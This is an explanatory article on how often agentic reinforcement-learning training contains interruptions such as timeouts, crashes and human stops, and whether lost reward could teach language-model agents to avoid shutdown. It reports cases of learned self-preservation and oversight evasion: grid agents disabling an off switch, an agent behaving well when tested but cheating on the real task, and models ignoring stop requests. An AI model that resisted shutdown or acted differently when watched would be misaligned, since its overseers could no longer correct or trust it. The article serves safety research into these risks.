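# How often agentic reinforcement learning environments contain interruption-like events

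## How language-model agents are trained by trial and error

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many turns by calling tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web browser. Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model's internal weights to make what it did in its better attempts more likely. The practice has become a large business. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year.

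An attempt can end before the agent has finished because it reaches a limit on steps or time, the machine running it fails, or a person stops it. If the agent loses reward each time, training could in principle teach it to avoid being interrupted, which would be a problem if people later needed to switch it off. How worrying this is depends on how often interruptions happen during training, whether the lost reward affects the model, and whether the agent could have done anything to avoid them.

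### One coding task from start to finish

An environment consists of a task, the computer state the agent works in, and the check that scores the result. According to Barber and Denain, some people use the word for a single container with one task, while others use it for a whole collection of containers. In coding work, an environment more often has just one task.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of a login page that lets a user in when the password field is empty. The agent has to find the fault in the code and fix it. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system developed mainly at Huawei. A bug like this would pass through that system roughly as follows.

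Each attempt starts in a new sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the faulty program. Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that each attempt needs its own sandbox because agents change things. If several attempts shared a disk, one agent's edits would appear in the middle of another's work.

The model interacts with the sandbox only through the harness, a program that passes messages and tool calls between them. On each turn, the harness sends the model the task and the history so far, the model writes text that includes a command (such as a search of the code for the word "password"), and the harness runs the command and adds the output to the history. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average attempt took 47 turns at the start of training and 83 by the end. Across 3,699 attempts, the mean duration was about 15 minutes, and the slowest 1% took more than 53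 minutes. Longer attempts have more opportunity to hit a limit or a fault.

A rollout, or trajectory, is the whole attempt from the first prompt to the end, including every action and observation. It ordinarily ends when the agent submits its repair. A verifier, which is an automatic check and usually a set of tests, then turns the final state into a reward. For the login bug, the tests would try an empty password and a missing one, and confirm that the program refuses both. Verifiers of this kind commonly rerun older tests as well, in case the repair broke something else. What the agent wrote about its own work does not count. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the result depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

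The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If a time limit ends an attempt one edit before the repair is complete, the attempt receives 0, the same as one that never found the login code.

### From a score to a change in the model

A lone score of 1 carries little information, because the task might be so easy that the model always gets it right. The usual remedy is to let the model attempt the same task several times, each time in its own sandbox, and to compare. The advantage of a rollout is how much better it scored than the average of its group:

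$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $K$ is the number of attempts, which Du and colleagues set to eight. Suppose three of the eight repair the login bug. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The training program then makes the tokens (the word fragments a model writes) in the successful attempts a little more probable and those in the failed attempts a little less probable.

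Laboratories vary this calculation. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Wolfe calls the most common algorithm, also divides by the group's standard deviation. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the formula, which yields +1.29 and −0.77 in this example. *SWE-Master* (2026), an account of training a software agent, compares each attempt with the mean of the others, which yields +0.71 and −0.43. Neither variation changes the signs. Some developers have stopped using groups. Wolfe quotes the makers of the model GLM-5.2, who found group comparison awkward for very long tasks and switched to a critic, a learned estimate of how well an attempt should be going. With a critic, an attempt that scores zero still falls below the baseline if the critic's estimate was above zero.

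All of these methods can assign blame imprecisely. In the version that *CUA-SWE* (2026) describes, every token the model generated in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a sensible early search receives the same −0.375 as the botched edit at the end. Over thousands of attempts, much of this unfairness averages out because sensible searches also appear in successful attempts. Overall, training discourages behavior that is more common in low-scoring attempts than in high-scoring ones, whatever the reason for the low scores. If slow, repetitive checking tends to precede a timeout, and timeouts score zero, slow checking becomes rarer.

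When all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under one harness, such groups made up 44.7% of the total in Du and colleagues' first pass through their tasks and 51.4% in the last, because the number of groups with eight successes rose by more than the number with eight failures fell.

An interruption can break the tie between scores. Suppose the agent would have repaired the bug in all eight attempts, but a crash ends one and the system scores it zero. The mean score is now 7/8, the crashed attempt has an advantage of −0.875, and the group's entire learning signal comes from the crash. On a task the agent never solves, the same crash has no effect because the attempt would have scored zero anyway. Interruptions therefore affect training most on tasks the model can already do, and these become more common as the model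 improves.

### Masking

A developer who wants a crash to teach the model nothing can mask the rollout, which means giving it zero weight in the update, so that it neither rewards nor punishes what the agent did. A reward of zero is a different thing. It counts as a failure, and the update acts on it. Go back to the group with three successes and suppose that one of the five failures was really a crash:

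| Treatment of the crashed attempt | Push on the crashed attempt | Each of the 3 successes | Each of the 4 ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored zero | −0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Masked, but still counted in the group's mean | none | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Masked and left out of the mean | none | +0.571 | −0.429 |

Du and colleagues leave the masked attempt out of the comparison, while *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a paper on an agent for online research, keeps it in the mean.

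The word also has a more routine use. Agent training normally skips the text that tools returned, since the model did not write it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says to train only on the tokens in the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer. This rule applies to every rollout, interrupted or not, and a bad score still counts against the agent's own commands.

Developers disagree about which events to mask. The SWE-Master team sets the reward and the mask according to how an attempt ends. If the container fails to start, both are zero. If the agent runs out of time, turns or tokens, the system submits the repair as it stands, gives half the reward if it passes the tests, and keeps the attempt in the update. Du and colleagues also mask infrastructure failures, but let attempts that reach a turn or token limit keep the verifier's score. The SynPlanResearch-R1 team masks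 attempts that reach those limits. The training recipe DAPO likewise masks any answer still unfinished at the maximum length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues for this because a penalty would fall on text that was correct up to the cutoff. Reaching a turn limit in mid-task can therefore make the agent's behavior less likely in one system and have no direct effect on it in another.

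### The argument in four premises

The safety concern about interruptions rests on four premises:

1. Training contains events that cut attempts short and cost the agent reward.
2. The lost reward reaches the update.
3. The agent's conduct can change the chance of the event.
4. What the agent learns in this way carries over to situations in which people try to shut it down.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates learning from rewards with a hypothetical warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going outside to carry boxes in. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, for a reward of 0. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from its rewards will tend to stay indoors and sort. It has learned to avoid interruption, although nobody intended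 that and the robot needs no concept of being switched off.

A better-known argument for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown is that an agent with almost any goal can work out that it will achieve more if it stays on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell in its summary of the idea: "You can't fetch the coffee if you are dead." The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the inference in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), pointing out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that these could conflict with self-preservation. The frequency of interruptions in training has little bearing on this dispute, because an agent could reason its way to self-protection without ever having been interrupted. Frequency does matter for a learned tendency like the warehouse robot's, which develops only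 through exposure to interruptions.

All four premises are empirical, but they need quite different kinds of evidence. If the first three are true, some pressure against interruption within training follows from how the update works, without further evidence.

Developers can count how often interruptions reduce reward. The SWE-Master team found that early in training about 20% of attempts ran out of tokens or turns and scored zero, and that roughly a quarter of those had already fixed the bug but not submitted the repair. Where a developer has published its training code, it is easy to check whether the lost reward affects the model's updates. Masking interrupted attempts may not fully solve the problem. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is also likely to bias what an agent learns.

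An agent can do little about a failing disk, but it has considerable influence over whether it reaches a turn limit. The obvious way to avoid the limit is to finish sooner. Developers want agents to learn this habit, which is quite different from resisting shutdown, and SWE-Master's environment encourages it by reporting the number of remaining steps after each turn.

That distance is the problem with the last premise, which looks like the weakest of the four. Thorstad, criticizing a different model of how training shapes behavior toward shutdown, argues that language models respond to new situations using features they have learned to recognize, so experience does guide them in unfamiliar cases. On that view, a model's behavior in a new case depends largely on which features it has learned. A turn limit and a person's request to stop both leave the work unfinished, but the request comes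 from someone who may have a good reason for it, and a model may well have learned to give that difference more weight than the similarity.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how seven models respond to being stopped by inserting stop requests into recorded agent work. When the requests came as plain text, with no way to check the sender, the models failed to comply with 31.1% of those that cited a nearly exhausted token budget on one set of terminal tasks, compared with 3.1% of those that cited a human overseer. The experiment did not trace this behavior to training. Token budgets used in training may contribute to the gap, but some of the models' replies suggest a simpler explanation, that the models treat a budget warning as a cue to finish quickly.

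## What counts as an interruption-like event

An interruption-like event is anything that stops, suspends or resets an agent's attempt at a task, other than the agent's own decision to finish. A power failure qualifies, and so does a person pressing a stop button. Submitting a bad repair is an ordinary failure, not an interruption, because the agent chose to finish.

Developers often classify these events by whether the model caused them, which can mislead. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a paper on a training system for agents, lists timeouts alongside network issues and harness crashes as failures unrelated to the model. That is true of some timeouts, but an agent can also cause one by spending all its allotted time rereading one file.

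The table below gives the usual answers for seven kinds of event. A budget limit is a preset cap on turns, tokens or elapsed time. A command timeout stops a single command that has run too long. A killed process is one the operating system ends for some other reason, often because it used too much memory. A reset returns the shell or the whole sandbox to an earlier state. Preemption takes machines away from a running job so another job can use them. "Varies" marks answers that depend on the training system.

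| Event | Does it end the attempt? | Does the agent observe it? | Does it lower the reward used in training? | Can the agent affect its probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget limit | Yes | Varies: some harnesses show a countdown | Varies: penalty, normal score or masking | Yes, by finishing sooner |
| Command timeout | Usually not | Yes, as an error | Only through lost time and work | Yes, by choosing other commands |
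| Killed process | Usually not | Usually, as a failed command | Only through lost time and work | Often, through memory use |
| Container crash | Usually | Varies: nothing, an error or empty output | Varies: retry, masking or zero | Sometimes |
| Reset | Varies: a shell restart does not | Varies: settings or files may vanish | Varies | Sometimes |
| Preemption | Varies: some systems resume the attempt | Usually not | Varies | Almost never |
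| Stop by a person | Yes, unless the person lets it resume | Varies | Varies | Yes, if the person reacts to its conduct |

The reward column varies most, even for a single kind of event. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training agents to act safely, gives a fixed reward of −0.5 to any attempt that the token limit cuts off. Du and colleagues keep the verifier's score for attempts that reach a turn or token limit but mask those that run out of clock time, so budget limits within one system can affect the model differently.

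A recorded zero does not always act as a punishment. *Code-A1* (2026) jointly trains one model to write code and another to write tests, and it retries a failed execution up to five times. If the sandbox still does not respond, the whole group of attempts receives zero, and the model learns nothing from a group of identical scores.

An attempt can continue after its sandbox breaks. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent from the company Kuaishou, describes a fault that could leave the agent with empty output for about 40 more steps. The agent could see that its commands returned nothing, but could not see why.

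### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning theory has a related distinction between termination and truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a widely used software library for training environments that separates the two. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, and typically means that it has succeeded or failed. An attempt is truncated when time runs out but it could have continued. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly distinguish these endings.

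The difference matters to any method that estimates values. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the learner moves its estimate toward a target. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the correct target for a task that would naturally continue past the time limit:

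$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $\hat{v}(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Using the estimate $\hat{v}(s')$ in place of rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a simulated robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, could stay upright forever, and is trained with a discount factor of 0.99. The value of standing upright is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If a time limit cuts off the attempt and the learner treats this as truncation, the target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, which is correct. If the learner treats it as termination, the target is 1. The same upright pose then has a target of 100 in the middle of an attempt and 1 at the end, and the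 learner's value estimate settles somewhere between them.

Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated one-legged robot. Trained in attempts of only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. They argue that the correction is valid for any early ending that does not come from the task itself, which would include a crash. If the value estimate is accurate, the agent loses nothing on average from an interruption handled this way.

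When a deadline is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend showing the agent how much time is left. One of their examples starts the agent in a safe place, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. The jump lands it in a trap, where it gets a reward of -1 for every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that cannot see the remaining time can do no better than never jumping. In another example, a robot that could see its remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, gaining distance and falling over only when it no longer mattered.

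A hidden deadline can also appear avoidable when it is not. If an agent waits in its starting position for a whole attempt of $T$ steps, the attempt ends there on one step in $T$. If it always moves away at once, the attempt never ends there. The deadline is the same in both cases, but the starting position looks safer to the learner in the second.

Applying this to language-model agents is awkward. A turn limit is part of the task if users will impose the same limit; otherwise it is an accident of training. Group comparison also provides no value estimate for unfinished work to replace the missing reward, so the developer has to score the attempt as it stands or mask it. A critic, such as the one used to train GLM-5.2, would supply that estimate.

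Human stops fit neither category well. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models an observer, such as a person, who may end an attempt because of what the agent has done so far. Under Towers and colleagues' definition, an ending that depends on the agent's state is a termination, even if the task is unfinished. The agent is supposed to learn from these stops what the person dislikes, and to avoid being interrupted by behaving better.

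### Hard cases

If the harness kills a command after 60 seconds and the agent carries on, the attempt has not been interrupted. It would be interrupted if the kill also took down the sandbox. Command timeouts still belong in the table because the agent sees the result and can try something else within the same attempt. A timeout can also fail to stop every process the command started. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service at Amazon that kills a timed-out command together with its processes. In the paper's tests, this worked in seven of eight scenarios. In the eighth, a process running in its own session survived.

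A timeout during grading interrupts the verifier, not the agent, which has already finished. Yan and colleagues found that one version of their grader stopped test runs after 300 seconds because a setting was missing. Known correct repairs failed, then passed again when the limit was 1,800 seconds. An agent trained on such scores would lose reward for correct work. The agent might still contribute to a timeout by writing slow code, which makes the tests take longer.

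Context compaction is a borderline case. When the history grows too long for the model to read, some harnesses replace the older part with a summary. The agent may lose details it needed, but compaction falls outside the definition because the task, the files and the attempt all continue. It still affects training, because the text the model saw no longer forms one continuous record. Du and colleagues exclude histories that compaction has rewritten, while the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes splitting one session into several training samples that may share the same final result.

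An agent that crashes its own container has been interrupted, even though it caused the crash. Yan and colleagues reproduced a case in which a command printed endless output. An older version of their control program kept storing the output until it reached a 2-gigabyte memory limit, and the system killed it after less than ten seconds. The newer version discards the excess, so the same command runs until its normal 20-second timeout. The agent behaved identically in both cases, so the software version determined whether the command ended in a crash or a timeout.

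In this last case, if the system labels the crash an infrastructure failure and masks it, the agent never learns to avoid the command. But if every crash scores zero, the agent also loses reward for faults it didn't cause.

### How training systems record the reason

Choosing between these treatments requires a record of why each attempt ended. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a published training recipe from Amazon, describes one way to keep it. An attempt ends when the model gives a final response without calling a tool, exhausts a budget of tool calls or iterations, or reaches a limit on output or context length, or when a runtime error occurs. The software labels each outcome with a termination reason from a fixed set, so the training program can distinguish completion from budget exhaustion, context overflow and execution failure.

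Chang and colleagues handle interruption-like events differently depending on the stage of training. When training the coding agent, they label attempts "aborted" if they fail because a sandbox did not start, a verifier timed out or a connection dropped, and remove them from the group before calculating advantages. In the earlier stages for reasoning and single-answer coding, they mask answers that the length limit cuts off. The search agent, which may make up to 100 tool calls, receives a reward of −0.1 if it exhausts its budget without answering.

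That small penalty can be the only difference in reward within a group of attempts. The search agent makes 16 attempts at each question. If 15 end in wrong answers that score 0 and one runs out of budget, the mean reward is −0.00625, so the interrupted attempt has an advantage of about −0.094 and each wrong answer has one of about +0.006. Training on that question slightly favors answering wrongly over not answering.

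The labels describe how an attempt ended but don't always show why. "Execution failure" could cover both a dead disk and an agent that used up its machine's memory. None of the four outcomes is a stop by a person, probably because nobody watches individual attempts when one training stage runs 3,072 of them per step. Du and colleagues did stop an entire training run by hand when it was failing. Any attempts still under way could not have taught the model anything, since no further update followed.

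Even coarse labels help with diagnosis. In another of Du and colleagues' runs, the score on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. The termination reasons pointed to a fault in task setup rather than a worse model, and only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the verifier.

### "How often" depends on what is counted

Published reports use several different denominators to calculate interruption rates. Suppose 1% of commands time out independently, and the agent runs one command per turn. In the run by Du and colleagues in which attempts grew from 47 turns to 83, the share of attempts with at least one timeout would rise from 38% to 57%, while the rate per command would stay at 1%.

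In one check of 280 tasks, Yan and colleagues found that nine (3.2%) produced no grading result because their sandboxes took too long to start. This is a rate per environment, and the share of attempts affected would depend on how often training used those nine tasks. The same team also lost whole training jobs, 19 during one round of machine updates and 8 during a later one, and a single job can have dozens of attempts under way.

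The number of training samples may not match the number of attempts. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents inside the harnesses they will later use, notes that the number of samples can vary from one rollout to another. If long attempts yield more samples and are also more likely to be interrupted, interrupted attempts will account for a larger share of samples than of attempts.

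The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives three figures that could easily be confused. Before repairs to the system, about 16% of the early attempts in an audit contained at least one sandbox fault, timeouts invalidated 6–7% of all attempts, and a separate fault corrupted the verifier's output on 6–7% of samples. Adding these figures could count the same attempt more than once. The 16% is also not an interruption rate, because an attempt can contain a fault and still finish.

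One of the four campaigns that Yan and colleagues report had 40,039 sandbox failures in 453,155 attempts to start an agent session, or 8.8%. Their system retries after a failure, and at most 14,122 of 427,239 requests, or 3.3%, still failed after a retry. Both percentages are poor measures of how often agents were interrupted, because nearly all the failures happened before an agent could start work. Of the 40,039 failures, 39,834 were failures to create a sandbox, and another 203 were sandboxes that were not ready in time. Only two, one evicted sandbox and one that stopped responding, could have interrupted an agent already at work.

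## When lost reward teaches an agent to avoid interruption

An interruption is exogenous if the agent's actions do not change its probability, and behavior-contingent if they do. On average, training can teach an agent to avoid only the behavior-contingent kind, because nothing the agent does makes the exogenous kind less likely. Whether an interruption is exogenous depends on what the agent is able to do.

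### A fixed chance of losing the reward

Suppose every attempt has the same probability $p$ of a crash that wipes out its reward, whatever the agent does. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward without crashes, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. With crashes, the average reward and its gradient (the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average fastest) become

$$J_p(\theta) = (1-p)\,J(\theta), \qquad \nabla J_p(\theta) = (1-p)\,\nabla J(\theta).$$

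The factor $1-p$ makes the step smaller but doesn't change its direction. If one way of repairing the login bug works 60% of the time and another works 40% of the time, a crash rate of 10% lowers these figures to 54% and 36%. Training still favors the better repair, but slightly more slowly. Scoring crashes at −0.5 instead of 0 doesn't change the direction either, since it subtracts the same amount from the average reward of both repairs.

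Crashes make individual updates noisier. If an agent otherwise always solves a task, a 10% crash rate means that 57% of its groups of eight attempts contain at least one crash, and the update then discourages whatever the agent did before the crash. This effect cancels out over many updates because crashes are equally likely after good and bad behavior. If some tasks crash more often than others, training gives those tasks less weight, but the agent still does not learn to avoid crashes.

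### A hazard at every step

Now suppose that a crash can come at any step, with probability $h$. A plan that takes $T$ steps and would otherwise succeed with probability $q$ is worth

$$q\,(1-h)^T.$$

With $h = 0.01$, a 20-step plan that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 0.9 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.74. An 80-step plan that always succeeds is worth 0.99⁸⁰, or about 0.45. Without crashes the longer plan would be better, but at this crash rate, training favors the shorter one. The two plans are worth the same at a hazard of about 0.18% per step, or roughly one crash every 570 steps.

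The agent cannot change the chance of a crash at any given step, but it can choose how many steps to take. The same crash is therefore exogenous at a single step but behavior-contingent over the whole attempt.

A constant hazard has the same effect as discounting later rewards. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) interprets the discount factor as the probability that an attempt continues for another step, so a 1% hazard per step corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99. The same is true of hazards that change over time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), the discount on a reward equals the probability that the attempt is still running when the reward arrives. For instance, a limit of 100 turns has no hazard until the last turn, so it does not favor a 20-step plan over an 80-step one.

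A hazard that varies between machines penalizes long plans less than a uniform hazard with the same average. If half of the machines never crash and the other half crash at 2% of steps, the average hazard is still 1% per step, but the sure 80-step plan is worth about 0.60 instead of 0.45.

Hardware faults probably create only mild pressure to work quickly. Even if machines failed once every 1,000 minutes, which would be quite unreliable, a 15-minute attempt (the average in Du and colleagues' system) would finish without a failure 98.5% of the time, and a 53-minute attempt about 95% of the time.

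### An action that removes the hazard

Suppose the agent can also take a two-step action that removes the hazard for the rest of the attempt. Only those two steps are then exposed to the hazard, so the sure 80-step plan is worth 0.99², or about 0.98.

| Plan | Value without the avoiding action | Value with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, succeeds 90% of the time | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 80 steps, always succeeds | 0.45 | 0.98 |

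If the agent follows the long plan and takes the avoiding action in half of its attempts, the mean reward is about 0.71. Attempts that include the action have an average advantage of +0.27, and those without it average −0.27, so training strongly reinforces avoidance. Training also now favors the long plan over the short one, so it no longer pushes the agent toward speed.

The crashes are the same as before, but the agent's available actions have changed. Whether an event is "exogenous" therefore always depends on what the agent can do. For example, the program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing could do so only because pausing was one of its available actions.

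*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test of this kind. An agent has to pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point for every step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the map disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a longer route. A frozen agent ends up with about −100 points and a successful one with around 40, so the button is worth about 70 points on average, far more than the agent loses on the detour. Without the button, the same 50% chance would be exogenous.

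Thorstad discusses a related theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has also proposed training agents to be neutral about how long their trajectories last. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that someone else presses it. Under Thornley's assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button. Ordinary training rewards also depend only on outcomes if the verifier checks only the final state. For example, tests for the login page give the same score whether or not the agent disabled a timeout along the way.

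The same arithmetic applies to tampering and to good engineering. Using less memory also lowers the chance of a crash, so training reinforces it too.

### What masking changes

Masking removes the penalty for an interrupted attempt, but it can still influence what the agent learns. Suppose an attempt that follows some strategy survives with probability $s$, would earn reward $r$, and is compared with a baseline $b$. Since the update ignores the attempts that do not survive, the expected push on the strategy is

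$$s\,(r-b).$$

If $s$ is the same for every strategy, masking only scales the update down. If $s$ differs between strategies, the more often a successful strategy is interrupted, the less training reinforces it.

Suppose a quarter of attempts use a thorough strategy, a quarter use a quick one, and half use a wrong approach that always fails. The thorough and quick strategies always solve the task unless interrupted. Thorough attempts finish without interruption 50% of the time, quick ones 90%, and wrong ones 70%. The table gives the expected push toward or away from each strategy under different treatments of the interrupted attempts.

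| Strategy | No interruptions | Scored zero | Masked and left out of the mean | Masked but counted in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | +0.50 | +0.15 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| Quick | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.45 | +0.59 |
| Wrong | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.25 |

Scoring interruptions as zero creates a gap of 0.40 between two equally good strategies. Masking the interrupted attempts halves the gap to 0.20 if the baseline is computed only from the remaining attempts. If the masked attempts still count as zeros in the group's mean, as in the SynPlanResearch-R1 system, the gap is 0.26.

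The bottom row shows an effect in the opposite direction. Masking also keeps bad behavior from being corrected, because a failed attempt left out of the update can't discourage the agent from repeating it. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example where this leads an agent to seek out interruption. The agent chooses between route A, worth one third on average, and route B, worth one half (ignoring discounting). Route A sometimes leads to a poor outcome, where the agent is always interrupted. If the learner deletes the interrupted episodes, it sees only route A's good outcomes and estimates the route's value at two thirds. The agent then switches to route A and is interrupted more often than before.

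So masking can push an agent either toward interruption or away from it, depending on whether the interruptions hit attempts that would have succeeded or failed. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, work out the effect for answers that a length limit cuts off. Let $R$ be the reward, $C$ the event that an attempt finishes, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability the model gives to everything it did. Their two main results fit in one equation:

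$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta \mid C\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]-b\big)\,\nabla\log P(C)$$

The left side is the average update from finished attempts. The first term on the right improves the reward among those attempts, and the second changes how often attempts finish. If the baseline $b$ is the average reward of finished attempts, the second term is zero, and the update doesn't directly encourage the agent to finish. If the baseline also includes interrupted attempts, and those score lower, the second term is positive and training favors avoiding interruption, even though no interrupted attempt enters the update.

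Once the model always solves the tasks it gets to finish, a baseline that includes interrupted attempts leaves an update that only pushes the model toward finishing. Computing the baseline from uninterrupted attempts alone removes this pressure, because every advantage is then zero.

Zhou and colleagues tested these choices by training a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 coding problems with PPO, an algorithm that takes its baseline from a critic. They limited each answer to 32,768 tokens. When they masked cut-off answers for both the model and the critic, the reward among finished answers rose, but the share of unfinished answers approached 100%. When they masked them only for the model, so that the critic still learned from them, the overall reward was higher and fewer answers hit the limit, though reward dropped suddenly near step 160. In this comparison, they ran each method only once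 and used single answers, not agents working over many turns. But unfinished answers also increased under full masking in a second experiment on mathematics problems.

How much this matters depends on how common interruptions are. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the distortion from masking is at most proportional to the share of attempts lost, so a crash rate of 1% can cause only a small distortion. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which masking removed most of the batch. Too few attempts remained in each group for their scores to differ, and the model stopped improving until the developers raised the length limit.

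Some developers avoid masking for interruptions that the agent could have prevented. *AgentOmnia* (2026), on training a general-purpose agent, warns that masking cut-off attempts may favor longer responses. Its training system discards attempts spoiled by outside faults, such as failed connections and unexpected shutdowns. It also discards attempts that reach the length limit, unless they show problems like repeated tool calls, in which case it gives them a negative reward. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a model for mathematics and code, compares several ways of masking cut-off answers but favors penalizing them, partly because the model then used its tokens more efficiently.

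Whenever the training system in *Let It Flow* (2025) filters out an attempt, it immediately starts a new one from the same initial state. This keeps the batch full, but the replacements are subject to the same selection, so the batch can still contain too many short attempts.

### Learning algorithms that ignore interruption

Some learning algorithms can ignore interruptions without any masking. Orseau and Armstrong, whose warehouse robot learned to stay indoors, wanted agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior:

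$$\pi'(a\mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here $\pi(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the agent would choose action $a$ after history $h$, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the behavior an interruption forces on it, such as standing still. $I(h)$ is the intended probability of an interruption, and $\theta_t$ (unrelated to the model's weights) is a cap that rises toward 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, after many interruptions of this kind, it still learns to act in the way that would be best if there were no more of them.

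Orseau and Armstrong give an example of an agent that fails this test. It can stay where it is and earn a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a second location and earn 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. But an interruption in the second location forces an action that earns no reward. If that happens at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account never moves.

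Whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate how much reward each action leads to and update that estimate after every step. Q-learning calculates the update as if the agent will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, which an interruption may have forced. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the forced action in the update is replaced with one the agent would have chosen itself.

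The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, so the cap $\theta_t$ has to rise slowly. If interruptions were certain from the start, the agent might never learn what happens after the point where they occur.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any situation where the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose. They distinguish two ways an agent might adapt. It can steer toward situations with less interference, for instance by disabling an off switch, or change its behavior to avoid triggering interference.

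They trained four algorithms on a version of the grid with the button. Q-learning and a form of Sarsa that uses the agent's intended next action left the off switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, and so did an evolution strategy, which tries variations of the agent's whole behavior and keeps those that earn more reward. Leike and colleagues had suggested that the outcome depended on whether an algorithm learns about the behavior it is currently following ("on-policy") or about some other behavior ("off-policy"). The modified Sarsa is on-policy and still left the switch alone, so that distinction does not predict the outcome.

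Another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments gave the agent a choice between a real task and a simulated one. In both, exploiting a flaw in the reward earned one point more than doing the work properly. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first tested it on the simulated one. If it cheated in the test, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3 points. The agent trained with Q-learning kept trying to cheat and getting caught. The one trained with the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in the real task, which earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure is preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

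Ignoring interference also has a drawback. In another grid, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those that disabled the switch avoided it.

### How much of this applies to language models

Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO and PPO, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions according to the reward that followed. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues state that unmodified policy gradient is not safely interruptible, but that a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

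Their experiment supports the first part of that claim. They trained A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, and Rainbow, a variant of Q-learning, on the grid with the button for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, but only after they changed the code so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had proposed.

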